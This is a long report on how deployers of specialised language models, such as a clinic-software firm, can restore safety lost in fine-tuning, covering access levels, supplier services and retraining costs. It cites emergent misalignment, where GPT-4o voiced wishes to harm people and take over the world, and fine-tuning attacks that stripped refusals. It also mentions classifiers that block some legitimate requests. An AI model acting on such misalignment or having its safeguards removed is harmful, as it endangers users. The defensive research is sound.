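With limits of 0.1 and 0.9, for example, β is 0.1 for a batch with no apparent risk, so the model learns mostly from the data, and 0.9 for a batch with the highest risk, so the model stays close to the reference model. The risk score comes from either a small classifier that uses the reference model's hidden states from before it answers, or another language model that rates the answers.

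In the test on 300 harmful examples, adaptive regularisation kept the attack success rate between 1.7 and 9.1 per cent. The model with the 9.1 per cent rate had started at 8.7 per cent, so its safety barely declined. A simpler constraint on fine-tuning that does not adapt to risk also did well, with rates of 4.3 to 14.0 per cent, so much of the benefit probably comes from having any constraint on training. To use either method, the supplier must be able to change the loss function. Adaptive regularisation also requires the supplier to run a safe reference model alongside the one in training.

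### Stopping early

Another option is to stop training before it does harm. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied this for *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow bad task makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, gave answers expressing a desire to harm people and take over the world.

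Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code. Both versions completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and a language model scored the completions. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as misaligned only if the version trained on insecure code scored significantly worse than the version trained on secure code. Most of the open models were unaffected. Two, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both of their training runs, and three more did so in one run.

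That left seven runs with misalignment. For each, Schreiber and Goldstein searched the *checkpoints*, copies of the weights saved every few steps during training, for the last one without a significant difference. In five runs, the model had learned at least 90 per cent of the task by that checkpoint. In the other two, it had learned only 75 and 87 per cent.

The evidence is encouraging for code but much less so for medicine. In the same study, all 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, on average only about 39 per cent of the way through the task. No checkpoint avoided misalignment while keeping 90 per cent of the task skill. This is a worst case, because a real medical supplier would train on good advice.

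The bigger limitation for specialised models is that the experiment compared two fine-tuned versions, so it couldn't detect any loss of safety that ordinary fine-tuning caused in both. It therefore doesn't show that early stopping preserves refusals. Guo and colleagues saw refusals collapse after training on just 100 harmless examples, so some models may have no useful stopping point.

Only someone who has the intermediate checkpoints can stop early. The clinic-software firm has the final weights and cannot recover earlier checkpoints from them, although a supplier could choose to publish those as well. Schreiber and Goldstein, who report that closed fine-tuning services don't provide intermediate checkpoints, instead cut the learning rate for GPT-4o to 3 per cent of the default. This removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of the task performance.

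### What release rules out

The table lists what someone needs in order to use each method.

| Method | When it acts | What its user must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Safety pretraining | Pretraining | The pretraining data and control of the run |
| Vaccine | Safety alignment | A model not yet aligned, alignment data and control of the run |
| Booster | Safety alignment | The same, plus harmful examples to simulate an attack |
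| Elastic Weight Consolidation | Fine-tuning | The aligned ancestor, domain data, safety examples and control of the loss |
| Mixing in safety examples | Fine-tuning | Domain data and safety examples |
| LARF, GradShield | Fine-tuning | The aligned ancestor, domain data and the ability to choose what enters the run |
| Adaptive regularisation | Fine-tuning | The aligned ancestor, domain data, a risk classifier or judge, and control of the loss |
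| Early stopping | Fine-tuning | Intermediate checkpoints and a safety test |

Every method in the table changes how a training run proceeds, and that run is over once the supplier releases the finished model. Nobody can then disturb the hidden states during alignment or leave a risky example out of the clinical data, however much money or skill the deployer has. This is the best support for Gan and colleagues' claim that third-party users lack control of the training process.

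A downloader can still retrain the released weights, and some methods carry over to a new run better than others. Mixing in safety examples carries over well, because the firm could train its medical model on refusals and some medical questions of its own. EWC is less useful, because if the firm took the released weights as θ*, the penalty would only preserve whatever safety the model still had, which might be none. If the firm used the ancestor's weights instead, the penalty would pull the model back towards its safer state, but the firm would have to identify and obtain that ancestor first.

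### When the deployer can still act

The timing argument does not apply if the deployer does the fine-tuning. The clinic-software firm could download an aligned general model, such as the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B, and specialise it. It would need clinical questions and answers that it has the right to use, a few hundred safety examples, suitable hardware and someone able to run the training. It could then use all the fine-tuning methods in the table, including early stopping, since it could save its own checkpoints. To use Vaccine or Booster, it would also have to align a base model itself, which is a much larger job. However, the firm downloaded a medical model to avoid doing this work.

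The firm could also repeat the supplier's training run with safety measures added. This is feasible if the ancestor model and the dataset are public and the supplier has documented its settings well enough for the new model to match the old one's medical skill. The firm's model card gives neither the dataset nor the ancestor model, so the firm would have to get them from the supplier.

Even full documentation might not be enough. EWC and adaptive regularisation can only preserve safety behaviour that the starting model already has, and the model card for the real MedLlama-3-8B lists Meta's unaligned base model as its parent. Repeating that run exactly, but with either method added, would therefore preserve no safety alignment. The firm would have to start from Meta's aligned version instead and check that the medical training worked equally well on it.

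The firm could also leave the training to the supplier and put its requirements in a contract. The supplier already has the data, the ancestor and perhaps the checkpoints, so it is best placed to use these methods. The firm would need a supplier willing to negotiate, which it doesn't have when it downloads a free model from a public repository. It would also need terms it can test. A promise to use Vaccine would be hard to verify from the finished weights, and the method might not work. The firm would do better to set maximum rates of attack success and over-refusal, measured on questions it chooses and keeps private, provided the contract requires the supplier to retrain a model that exceeds them.

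Finally, a fine-tuning service can build in the safeguards. Hu and colleagues designed GradShield for such services, and Alssum and colleagues assume a provider that controls both alignment and fine-tuning while the customer supplies the data. The firm would need its own clinical data, permission to upload them, and a service that uses such a safeguard. Research showing that a method suits fine-tuning services is not evidence that any service has adopted it.

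The firm would still have some control over training. In the arrangement Zhang and colleagues describe, a customer chooses the training data but can't change the loss function or the optimiser. The customer can therefore mix in safety examples, if the service accepts them, but can't use EWC, adaptive regularisation or Zhang and colleagues' own method, which removes from each training step the part that conflicts with refusals.

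### Transferring safety pretraining

Safety pretraining seems the method furthest out of a deployer's reach, since almost nobody can afford to pretrain a model again. Shang and colleagues tried to pass its benefits on to models that had not received it. They used SafeLM-1.7B as a teacher and an ordinary model as a student. The student writes its own continuations of prompts from the safety-pretraining data, and at each position l the training compares the student's token probabilities pₗ with the teacher's, qₗ. The loss is

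Σₗ KL(pₗ ‖ qₗ), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v))

and v runs over the possible next tokens. The student pays a high price for favouring a word that the teacher considers unlikely. A second loss, on general instructions and answers, helps the student keep its abilities.

With SmolLM2-1.7B as the student, the attack success rate after fine-tuning on GSM8K was 5.2 per cent, compared with 14.2 per cent with ordinary safety post-training, and the student's general ability did not suffer. When the student learned from the teacher's continuations instead of its own, the rate was 15.5 per cent, so the benefit depended on whose continuations were used. The gain was smaller for Llama-3-8B, a larger model from another family, where the rate was 11.9 per cent compared with 16.7 per cent. In a separate test with the smaller student, the gain disappeared once a fifth of the fine-tuning data was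 harmful.

A deployer with the weights and enough computing power could run this. The teacher, the students and the data are public, and Shang and colleagues promise to release their code on publication. The student can be a finished model rather than a fresh base model. One extension started from a finished model that reads both images and text. After later training on science questions, its attack success rate was 8.8 per cent, compared with 33.3 per cent for a model given ordinary safety fine-tuning. Shang and colleagues did not try a medical or legal model, and the clinic-software firm would probably have to add medical examples to the second loss to protect its model's specialised skill.

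However, the firm might gain little from using the method, because its advantage is that it makes safety survive later fine-tuning. Before any such fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 0.44 per cent for the Llama-3-8B student and 0.47 per cent for the version with ordinary safety post-training. If the firm plans to deploy its model without further training, ordinary safety training should work about as well. The method would be more useful to medical suppliers, who could apply it to Llama-3-8B before fine-tuning it on their clinical data.

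## What can a practitioner do at each level of access to a model?

After training, the safety measures a deployer can use depend on whether the supplier provides an API, the model's weights or, more rarely, the weights together with the data and code behind them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, which makes part of a system available, from access, which also requires the hardware, software and skill to use it. A deployer may therefore have a legal copy of a model's weights but lack the means to change them.

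### Six levels of access

The table lists the levels of access from least to most. A higher level doesn't always include everything in the lower ones, because a supplier may let customers fine-tune a model without showing them its token probabilities.

| What the deployer has | Safety measures that become possible | Still out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Text in and text out | Safety instructions in the prompt; a guard model that checks requests and answers; a risk report placed before the request | Anything that reads or changes the model's internal numbers |
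| Token probabilities | Measuring how close the model comes to refusing; limited steering by a guidance model | Steering through hidden states; any change to the weights |
| A supplier's fine-tuning service | Mixing in safety examples; training on better and worse answers; a lower learning rate; a choice of saved checkpoints | Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC); adaptive regularisation; weight patches; steering through hidden states |
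| Open weights run by a hosting company | The same as for text, plus token probabilities and fine-tuning if the host offers them | Weight patches and steering through hidden states, unless the host allows them |
| Downloaded weights | Steering through token probabilities or hidden states; pruning harmful weights; a new training run on the deployer's own data | Patches and penalties that need the aligned ancestor; filtering of the supplier's data |
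| Weights, aligned ancestor, training data and code | Patches computed from the ancestor; EWC; adaptive regularisation; data filtering; a repeat of the supplier's run with safety measures added | Changes to the ancestor's own pretraining and alignment |

Deployers who can only exchange text with a model can still screen that text for harm. OpenAI runs a free moderation service that scores text and images for categories of harm, and the customer decides whether to block the content or send it to a person for review. Since June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, customers can get these scores for both the prompt and the answer in the same response. A general service like this may miss the errors that matter most in a specialised field, such as a wrong dose of an ordinary medicine, because they involve no hate, violence or crime.

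The supplier may also run safeguards that the deployer doesn't control. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns users of its GPT-5.6 models that classifiers for cyber and biological misuse can block requests, including some legitimate ones. A clinic whose legitimate requests were blocked could complain or change supplier, but it couldn't adjust the classifiers.

Specialised models can be closed too. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Rosalind, a model for life-sciences research, to approved organisations for internal use. Those organisations use a specialised third-party model, the situation Gan and colleagues describe, but they cannot repair its weights because they have no access to them.

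Token probabilities let a deployer distinguish a model that refuses a dangerous request with near certainty from one that refuses by a narrow margin. The deployer can compare the scores for "I" and "Sure" as the first word of the answer, and can send the narrow cases for review. To steer a model by mixing in a guidance model's scores, the deployer has to choose each token itself. This isn't possible if the service returns scores only with a finished answer, because the service must also accept a partly written answer and continue it.

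A hosting company that runs open weights may give its customers no more access than a closed supplier does. Microsoft (2026), for instance, added DeepSeek V4 Pro to its Foundry platform through the hosting company Fireworks AI. Partnership on AI's *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* counts such hosted models as open access because the weights are public. If the host returns only text, the deployer can still download the weights and run them elsewhere, which a customer of a closed model can't do.

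### What the large suppliers offer

OpenAI has been withdrawing the access its customers would need for training-time measures. OpenAI's *Model optimization* lists four fine-tuning methods. The third column of the table below gives a way a customer could use each one to improve safety.

| Method | What the customer supplies | Possible safety use | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Requests with good answers | Pair dangerous requests with refusals | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano |
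| Vision fine-tuning | The same, with images | Teach refusals for requests that include images | GPT-4o |
| Direct preference optimisation | A better and a worse answer to each request | Prefer refusals to harmful answers, and useful answers to needless refusals | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano |
| Reinforcement fine-tuning | Requests and a grader that scores answers | Reward safe and useful answers | o4-mini |

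OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists safety among the goals the method can serve. So these services could support safety training, at least for customers whose data passed OpenAI's checks.

However, OpenAI closed the service on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and on 2 July to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Eight days later, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o, along with every fine-tuned version of them. A customer who trained one of these models just before the January deadline could use it for little more than a week, unless OpenAI agreed to sell dedicated capacity for longer. OpenAI gave three months' notice of these shutdowns, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six months.

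A customer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* pointed out that o4-mini, the only model available for reinforcement fine-tuning, was also due to shut down in 2026. OpenAI recommends replacing the retiring GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models with GPT-6 Luna, but its list of models open to fine-tuning includes none from the GPT-5 or GPT-6 families. A company that used the service to fix its model's refusals will therefore lose that fix when the model is shut down.

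According to tianpan.co's *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain* (2026), OpenAI's reason is that newer models follow instructions well enough for prompts to replace most fine-tuning, faster and more cheaply. That may be true of formatting and tone, but it is little evidence that prompts are enough for refusals, which have to hold when a user is trying to get around the instructions. The post compares a fine-tuned model to a private copy of somebody else's software, which has to be updated whenever the original changes. A customer who fine-tuned a model for safety would likewise have to train and test its refusals again for each new base model.

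Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, has kept more of this access open. In February 2026 it extended training on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini for current customers, according to *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on its Foundry blog. The post also mentioned an earlier promise to keep fine-tuned versions running after the base models retire. In May, Microsoft moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 to what it calls "gated" general availability, which presumably means customers need approval. It has also opened some downloadable models to fine-tuning, and in December 2025 it listed Qwen3 32B, Ministral 3B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.3 70B as new additions.

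It is less clear what Google, Anthropic and Amazon allow. Tessl, a software company, reported after OpenAI's announcement that Google still offered fine-tuning through Vertex AI, and Anthropic through Amazon's Bedrock. A vendor's blog is weak evidence of what those companies allow in late 2026, so deployers would need to check the companies' documentation for the models, methods and token probabilities on offer. Amazon also sells OpenAI's models through Bedrock, where GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 became available in June 2026 with features that vary by region.

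Token probabilities have also become scarcer. OpenAI's interface returns them as logarithms, or *logprobs*, but GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, doesn't return them. OpenAI tells customers of the GPT-6 family to stop requesting logprobs unless they set reasoning effort to "none", which turns off the model's reasoning before it answers. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow that setting, but Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't.

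The restriction predates GPT-6. Customers in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reported that GPT-5.1 returned some log probabilities while other GPT-5 models rejected the request with an error. In August 2025, Microsoft listed log probabilities as unsupported for reasoning models. A deployer who wants log probabilities from a GPT-6 model must use one of the less capable models in the family and switch off its reasoning.

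### Checks on the customer's training

Suppliers have good reason to check how customers fine-tune their models. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, describes how Qi, Zeng and colleagues broke the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo without access to its weights. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service and ten training examples, at a cost of less than $0.20.

OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model before release. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories of harm, including instructions for self-harm and advice on illegal acts, each with its own pass threshold. If too many of a model's answers fail in any category, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category it failed. The customer then has to fix the data and train again. None of the 13 categories covers over-refusal or the accuracy of medical answers. OpenAI also advises customers to run their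 own tests.

The test can also be unpredictable for a model's developer. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals, previously passed on exactly same dataset*, a customer reported that a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini had failed, although an earlier model trained on the same dataset with the same settings had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had made a change to stop this from happening again. This one complaint shows that a customer can lose a model through a change on the supplier's side, though not that the test is unreliable in general.

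As of March 2025, Microsoft scanned the training data and stopped the job if it found harmful content above a set severity. It then tested the trained model for harmful answers before allowing anyone to deploy it.

The scan of training data can hinder safety work. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, asked for help after Microsoft's service rejected training data because of violent content. Her organisation was building a classifier that needed those examples. It already had permission to change the content filters on its deployed models, but that permission didn't cover training data. A deployer who uploads dangerous requests paired with refusals could also have the data rejected, because the requests describe the harm that the scan is meant to detect.

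### Weights without a recipe, and data without weights

The measures open to a practitioner depend on whether they control the model's training and whether they have access to its weights, two conditions that Gan and colleagues list together. An API user has neither, but many practitioners have one without the other.

A fine-tuning customer has a good deal of influence over training. In OpenAI's service, the customer uploads at least ten examples and can set the number of epochs, the batch size (how many examples the model learns from at once) and a multiplier for the learning rate. The customer can also mix refusals into the training data or, as Schreiber and Goldstein did with GPT-4o, cut the learning rate. But OpenAI keeps the weights and gives the customer a model name to use in requests, so the customer can't compute a patch or read a hidden state.

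Early stopping is partly available too. Schreiber and Goldstein reported that closed services don't provide intermediate checkpoints, but OpenAI saves one at the end of each epoch and lets customers use the last three. One checkpoint per epoch is probably too few for a model whose refusals collapse early. A customer with 5,000 examples would get the first checkpoint only after the model had trained on all of them, while Guo and colleagues saw refusals collapse when training on 100.

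The clinic-software firm can copy its medical model, read every hidden state and change any weight, but it doesn't know what data, settings or earlier model were used to produce it. It could test a weight patch immediately if it could identify the right earlier model. The fine-tuning customer knows which model it started from and which examples it added, but it can't apply a patch.

This affects how widely the claim of unavailability applies. Publishing weights would help the fine-tuning customer, but the firm already has them. The firm would benefit from better documentation, which wouldn't give the customer any more control over its model. Within a single company, the person who can train a model may not be the person who can deploy it. Microsoft, for example, lets some users train a model but allows only others to deploy it.

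### When access exists only on paper

Memory is the most obvious barrier for someone who downloads a model. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of that generation, has 405 billion parameters. They take up 810 gigabytes at the original two bytes each, or 405 gigabytes when compressed to one byte each. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre card, holds 80 gigabytes. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running the compressed version takes at least eight of these cards, and running the original takes at least eleven, or twelve to handle the longest prompts that the model accepts. At about $25,000 per card, the cards alone cost between $200,000 and $300,000.

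Training needs far more memory than inference because the computer must also store gradients and optimiser state. Full fine-tuning of the same model takes 3.25 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 41 H100s. A deployer might therefore be able to run the model and apply an inference-time method, but not retrain all its weights.

For the clinic-software firm, the difference is much smaller. Running a model usually takes about 20 per cent more memory than its weights alone, so the firm's 16-gigabyte medical model needs roughly 19 gigabytes. If training memory grew in proportion to the number of parameters, full fine-tuning would take about 64 gigabytes, which fits on one H100, and a LoRA adapter would need less. A small firm could therefore overcome the memory barrier that rules out retraining the largest open models by renting a single card.

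A firm that has downloaded a model's weights may still lack easy access to its hidden states. Programs that serve a model to many users at once are built for speed, and a standard setup may return only text and perhaps token probabilities. The hidden states stay in GPU memory only briefly. To steer the model through them, someone has to run it with research software, or modify the serving program and keep the modification working through later updates. A firm without the skill to do this has the same practical options as a customer of a hosting company.

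Training code can be equally hard to use. Solaiman and colleagues note that published code may depend on libraries that only the original organisation has, in which case most of it won't run. A deployer may therefore be unable to repeat the training even when the supplier has published its weights, data and code.

Licence terms are another barrier, which Gan and colleagues' four requirements leave out. A permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 lets a deployer modify a model and sell products that use the result. Some Creative Commons licences are stricter. A NoDerivatives condition lets people make an adapted version but not share it, and a NonCommercial condition excludes commercial use even of an unmodified model. A specialised model can also carry two sets of terms, one from its supplier and one from the developer of the model it was derived from.

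If the medical model came with a NoDerivatives condition, the firm's right to use a retrained or patched version could depend on where it ran. Keeping that version on the firm's own servers would not count as sharing it, but installing it on the clinics' computers would, and the condition forbids sharing adaptations. A guard model avoids this problem because it leaves the medical model's weights unchanged. A NonCommercial condition would restrict the firm more, since it sells its software and would need a different licence before using the model at all.

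Some suppliers restrict use as well as modification. Partnership on AI recommends that suppliers publish licences that prohibit harmful applications. Such a licence need not prevent a deployer from making a model safer. It gives the supplier a legal claim against anyone who misuses the model, but it doesn't let the supplier take the model back. Partnership on AI points out that developers effectively can't shut down systems that others have built on released weights.

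An advantage of this permanence is that the clinic-software firm can keep a repaired model for as long as it has a machine to run it on, whereas OpenAI's customers will lose their fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models in January 2027, whatever they have invested in them. However, the firm also has to find out about safety problems and fix them itself, because a supplier that discovers a fault can publish a better version but can't replace the copy already in use.

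### How many practitioners are affected?

There is little evidence that practitioners are *often* unable to retrain models. Gan and colleagues cite none, and the figures that suppliers publish measure other things.

OpenAI has reported that thousands of organisations trained hundreds of thousands of models after it opened its fine-tuning service in August 2023. That is an average of at least 20 models per organisation, so counting models greatly overstates the number of customers. These figures also predate the closure of the service. In its February 2026 post, Microsoft mentions hundreds of customers using fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Neither company says how many of its customers tried to improve safety, or how many others wanted to fine-tune a model but couldn't.

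Counts from public repositories have a different weakness. The fine-tuned versions and adapters in Han and Takahashi's census were all made by people who could train a model, whereas Gan and colleagues' claim is about the practitioners who download them. Those practitioners leave little trace beyond a download count, which is a poor guide to their number because one company's servers may fetch the same file many times, and a student may fetch it once and never deploy it.

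To support the claim that users often cannot apply training-time safety methods, a survey would have to ask organisations that had deployed a specialised model whether they had tested its refusals, whether they had found a problem, and what had stopped them from training it away. Some would probably answer that they had never tried to retrain it. An organisation that hasn't tested its model has no reason to retrain it, and counting it among those that *cannot* retrain would make the technical constraints look more common than they are.

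Access to models changed in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI's customers are losing fine-tuning and, on its strongest models, token probabilities, so more of them can see only the model's text output. Microsoft's customers can now fine-tune several open models without running their own hardware. A deployer who wants to keep the option of safety training increasingly has to choose an open model at the start.

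## How much does safety retraining cost once tuning and testing are counted?

A deployer that downloads an open model keeps the option of safety training but still has to pay for it. Gan and colleagues name computing as the obstacle but give no figure for it, and it is only one item on the bill. The total is roughly

C = D + R(T + E),

where D is the cost of preparing data, R is the number of training runs, T is the cost of one run and E is the cost of testing the model it produces.

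### The computing bill for one run

As a common rule of thumb, training a model with N parameters on K tokens takes about 6 × N × K operations. For each token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. Generating an answer requires only the first two, so testing takes about 2 × N operations per token.

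Suppose the clinic-software firm retrains its 8-billion-parameter model with three passes over 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each. The run processes 1.5 million tokens and requires 7.2 × 10¹⁶ operations. An Nvidia A100, an older data-centre card than the H100, can perform at most 312 trillion operations per second. At 40 per cent of that peak, the run takes just under ten minutes.

Testing takes nearly as much computation as the training. If the firm uses 12,500 prompts, about as many as Han and Takahashi's audit, and each answer has 300 tokens, the model needs 6 × 10¹⁶ operations to generate the answers. At the same efficiency this would take eight minutes, but it usually takes longer because a model writes one token at a time and the card spends much of that time fetching weights from memory. At a tenth of the efficiency, the test takes 80 minutes, more than eight times as long as the training.

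A model with 70 billion parameters needs 8.75 times as many operations as the small model, so one training run takes about 1.4 card-hours. It also needs about 560 gigabytes of memory, if memory grows in proportion to size, so the firm would have to rent eight 80-gigabyte cards together. Rental prices vary by provider and change often. At an assumed $3 per card-hour, training the small model once costs about 50 cents and training the large one about $4.

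Some kinds of training cost more than ordinary fine-tuning. Preference training processes two answers for each request and also scores both with a frozen copy of the model, so it can cost nearly three times as much for the same number of requests. Reinforcement learning costs even more because the model has to write answers during training. Chhabra and colleagues are right that preference training is expensive by comparison, but if ordinary fine-tuning costs 50 cents, preference training would still cost only about $1.50.

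Published experiments also suggest that a single GPU is enough for small models. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using five datasets and four settings for each. They did all 80 runs on one A100 through Google Colab. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a safety-tuning run with only 800 examples, in batches of eight.

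### Balancing safety against the task

A firm that trains only on refusals may end up with a model that declines too much and forgets some of its medicine. The usual remedy is to train on both kinds of data and minimise

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + w L_safety(θ).

The task loss measures how badly the model predicts good medical answers, and the safety loss measures how badly it predicts refusals of harmful requests. The weight w is a hyperparameter. If it is too small, the medical data dominate and the model goes on answering dangerous requests, and if it is too large, the model learns to refuse but learns less medicine.

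How much room there is between those two failures depends on the data. Let g_t and g_s be the gradients of the task loss and the safety loss. When the two conflict, their inner product is negative, and we can write it as −c. To a first approximation, a small training step reduces both losses only if

c/‖g_s‖² < w < ‖g_t‖²/c.

For example, let g_t have length 2 and g_s length 1. If the cosine between them is −0.5, then c is 1 and any weight between 1 and 4 will work. If the cosine is −0.9, the range shrinks to between 1.8 and about 2.2. The gradients also change as the model learns, so a weight that works at the start of a run can fail later.

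In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues looked for workable weights. Their objective is α L_safety + (1 − α) L_task, which is equivalent to setting w = α/(1 − α). They fine-tuned the aligned Llama-3.1-8B on four kinds of task and identified the range of α where the model gained substantial skill while losing little safety. The range was fairly wide for code and narrow for maths, and some ranges barely overlapped. A firm therefore can't assume that a weight that worked for code will suit medicine, which was not among the four tasks.

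Under the paper's formula, a higher α should strengthen safety, but the paper describes it as improving task skill and weakening safety. The two weights were probably swapped somewhere. The finding that the best α depends on the task holds either way.

Their own method, *safety-preserving fine-tuning*, has no such weight. At each step it computes a task gradient from 64 examples and a safety gradient from a single refusal. If the two conflict, it arranges the gradients as tables that match the model's weights, finds the k strongest directions U in the safety gradient, and replaces the task gradient G with

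G − UUᵀG.

The method removes the part of the step that lies along those directions and keeps the rest. After training on database queries, the Llama model had an attack success rate of 0.0 per cent, compared with 28.5 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning, and its task score fell only from 98.3 to 98.0. For Mistral-7B, the attack success rate was 4.2 per cent instead of 34.5 per cent. With k at about 10, the extra calculation adds roughly 16 per cent to each step. The obstacle for a small firm is having to rewrite the training loop.

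Goel and colleagues also object to fixed weights, because a weak penalty fails on harmful data and a strong one holds back learning from harmless data. Their adaptive method varies the penalty, but the firm still has to choose its lower and upper limits.

Some methods need less careful tuning. *AsFT* (2025), which penalises changes that move a model's weights away from a safe region, reports that any penalty strength between 0.1 and 10 generally works well enough. If that holds for medical models, it removes a large part of the search. However, in the same experiments, two rival methods that train on safety examples worked only within a narrow range of learning rates, and downloaders are most likely to use methods of that kind.

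### Learning rates and averaged weights

Kim, Kwak and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) that poorly chosen training settings cause much of the safety loss that other researchers attribute to harmless data. They fine-tuned aligned models on ordinary instructions and varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes through the data and *gradient accumulation*, which combines the gradients from several batches before changing the weights. Smaller learning rates and larger batches generally did less harm to safety. When a gentler setting slowed learning, they trained for longer.

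They also tried keeping a running average of the weights during training:

θ̄ₜ = η θ̄ₜ₋₁ + (1 − η) θₜ.

Here θₜ stands for the weights after step t, θ̄ₜ for the average and η for a number between 0 and 1. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat on two sets of harmless instructions, Dolly and Alpaca. MT-Bench scores answer quality from 1 to 10.

| Training data | Method | Attack success rate (%) | MT-Bench |
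|---|---|---:|---:|
| Dolly | Ordinary settings | 15.96 | 4.46 |
| Dolly | Best settings found | 4.62 | 4.89 |
| Dolly | Averaged weights | 2.70 | 4.33 |
| Alpaca | Ordinary settings | 18.46 | 4.98 |
| Alpaca | Best settings found | 8.08 | 4.67 |
| Alpaca | Averaged weights | 3.08 | 5.38 |

Better settings cut the attack success rate by more than half in both cases, without any safety data. On Dolly they did about as well as mixing in safety examples, which left a rate of 4.81 per cent. They helped much less against the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak, which disguise their requests to evade refusals. The rate on these fell from 57.5 per cent to 48.9 with the best settings and to 37.3 with averaged weights. The best settings also lowered the model's score on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts from 80.5 to 74.8, while averaging left it almost unchanged.

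A firm should hesitate before copying the averaging method from the published description. Kim and colleagues give η as 0.1 in one place, but another table lists the same Dolly result under 0.25. With 0.25, the newest weights make up three-quarters of the average, and after ten steps the original model's share is about one part in a million. That average can hardly preserve what the original model knew, so either the code does something different or the explanation is wrong. Results also vary with η: at 0.01 the attack success rate was 10.19 per cent, and at 0.4 it was zero but the MT-Bench score dropped to 3.29.

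Other experiments support caution about learning rates but do not establish a single value to use. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025), harmfulness rose at rates above 5 × 10⁻⁵ and then levelled off. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) uses 5 × 10⁻⁵ for safety tuning of Llama and Qwen models, and 3 × 10⁻⁵ for Gemma-2-9B. Several of the methods it compares also have their own setting, such as the proportion of safety examples or the share of weights to freeze.

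Studies conflict on how the length of training affects safety. Zhang and colleagues found that safety kept eroding over twenty passes through the data. Kim and colleagues, using a low learning rate, saw the attack success rate fall from 15.56 to 8.56 per cent as training went on. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety generally worsened in the first two passes and then improved. The studies used different models, data and tests, so a firm can't resolve the conflict by reading them and has to run its own experiments.

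### Thirty-six runs

A modest search might cover four learning rates, three values of w and three mixtures of safety and medical data, which makes 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 runs. The table gives the computing time in A100 card-hours, assuming each test uses 12,500 prompts and runs at the slower speed.

| | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---:|---:|
| Training, one run | 0.16 | 1.4 |
| Testing, one run | 1.3 | 11.7 |
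| 36 runs of both | 54 | 471 |
| Cost at $3 per card-hour | $160 | $1,400 |

These figures exclude the cost of judging the answers. Having three guard models with 8 billion parameters read every answer would add a little over $40 to either column. Failed runs and idle time would increase the cost further.

Training the 8-billion-parameter model 36 times would take about 83 card-hours, or $250, assuming three passes over the 14,400 examples in Kim and colleagues' Dolly dataset and 500 tokens per example. That is much less than Kim and colleagues' warning that a full search of this kind "can be prohibitively expensive" would suggest. A finer search on a larger model could cost far more, but a small firm with a small model doesn't need one.

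One run per setting is also not quite enough. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found surprisingly large differences in safety results after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. The firm could repeat its five best settings twice each with different random seeds, which would add ten runs and about $45. It is harder to know which settings to vary and how to recognise a run that has gone wrong.

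### Repair with a single example

The strongest evidence that retraining takes few resources comes from *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as the study of fixed weights. The researchers fine-tuned aligned models until their refusals weakened. They then trained each model for ten passes, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, on one additional example, which paired a request for help bypassing system security checks with a polite refusal.

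The table shows results after fine-tuning on database queries (SQL), school maths problems (GSM8K) and conversation summaries (Samsum). The attack success rates are measured on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests.

| Model | Task | Original attack rate (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | After repair (%) | Task score before and after repair |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SQL | 1.5 | 18.5 | 0.0 | 98.3, 98.3 |
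| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 84.9, 84.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Samsum | 1.5 | 30.9 | 0.0 | 71.3, 71.3 |
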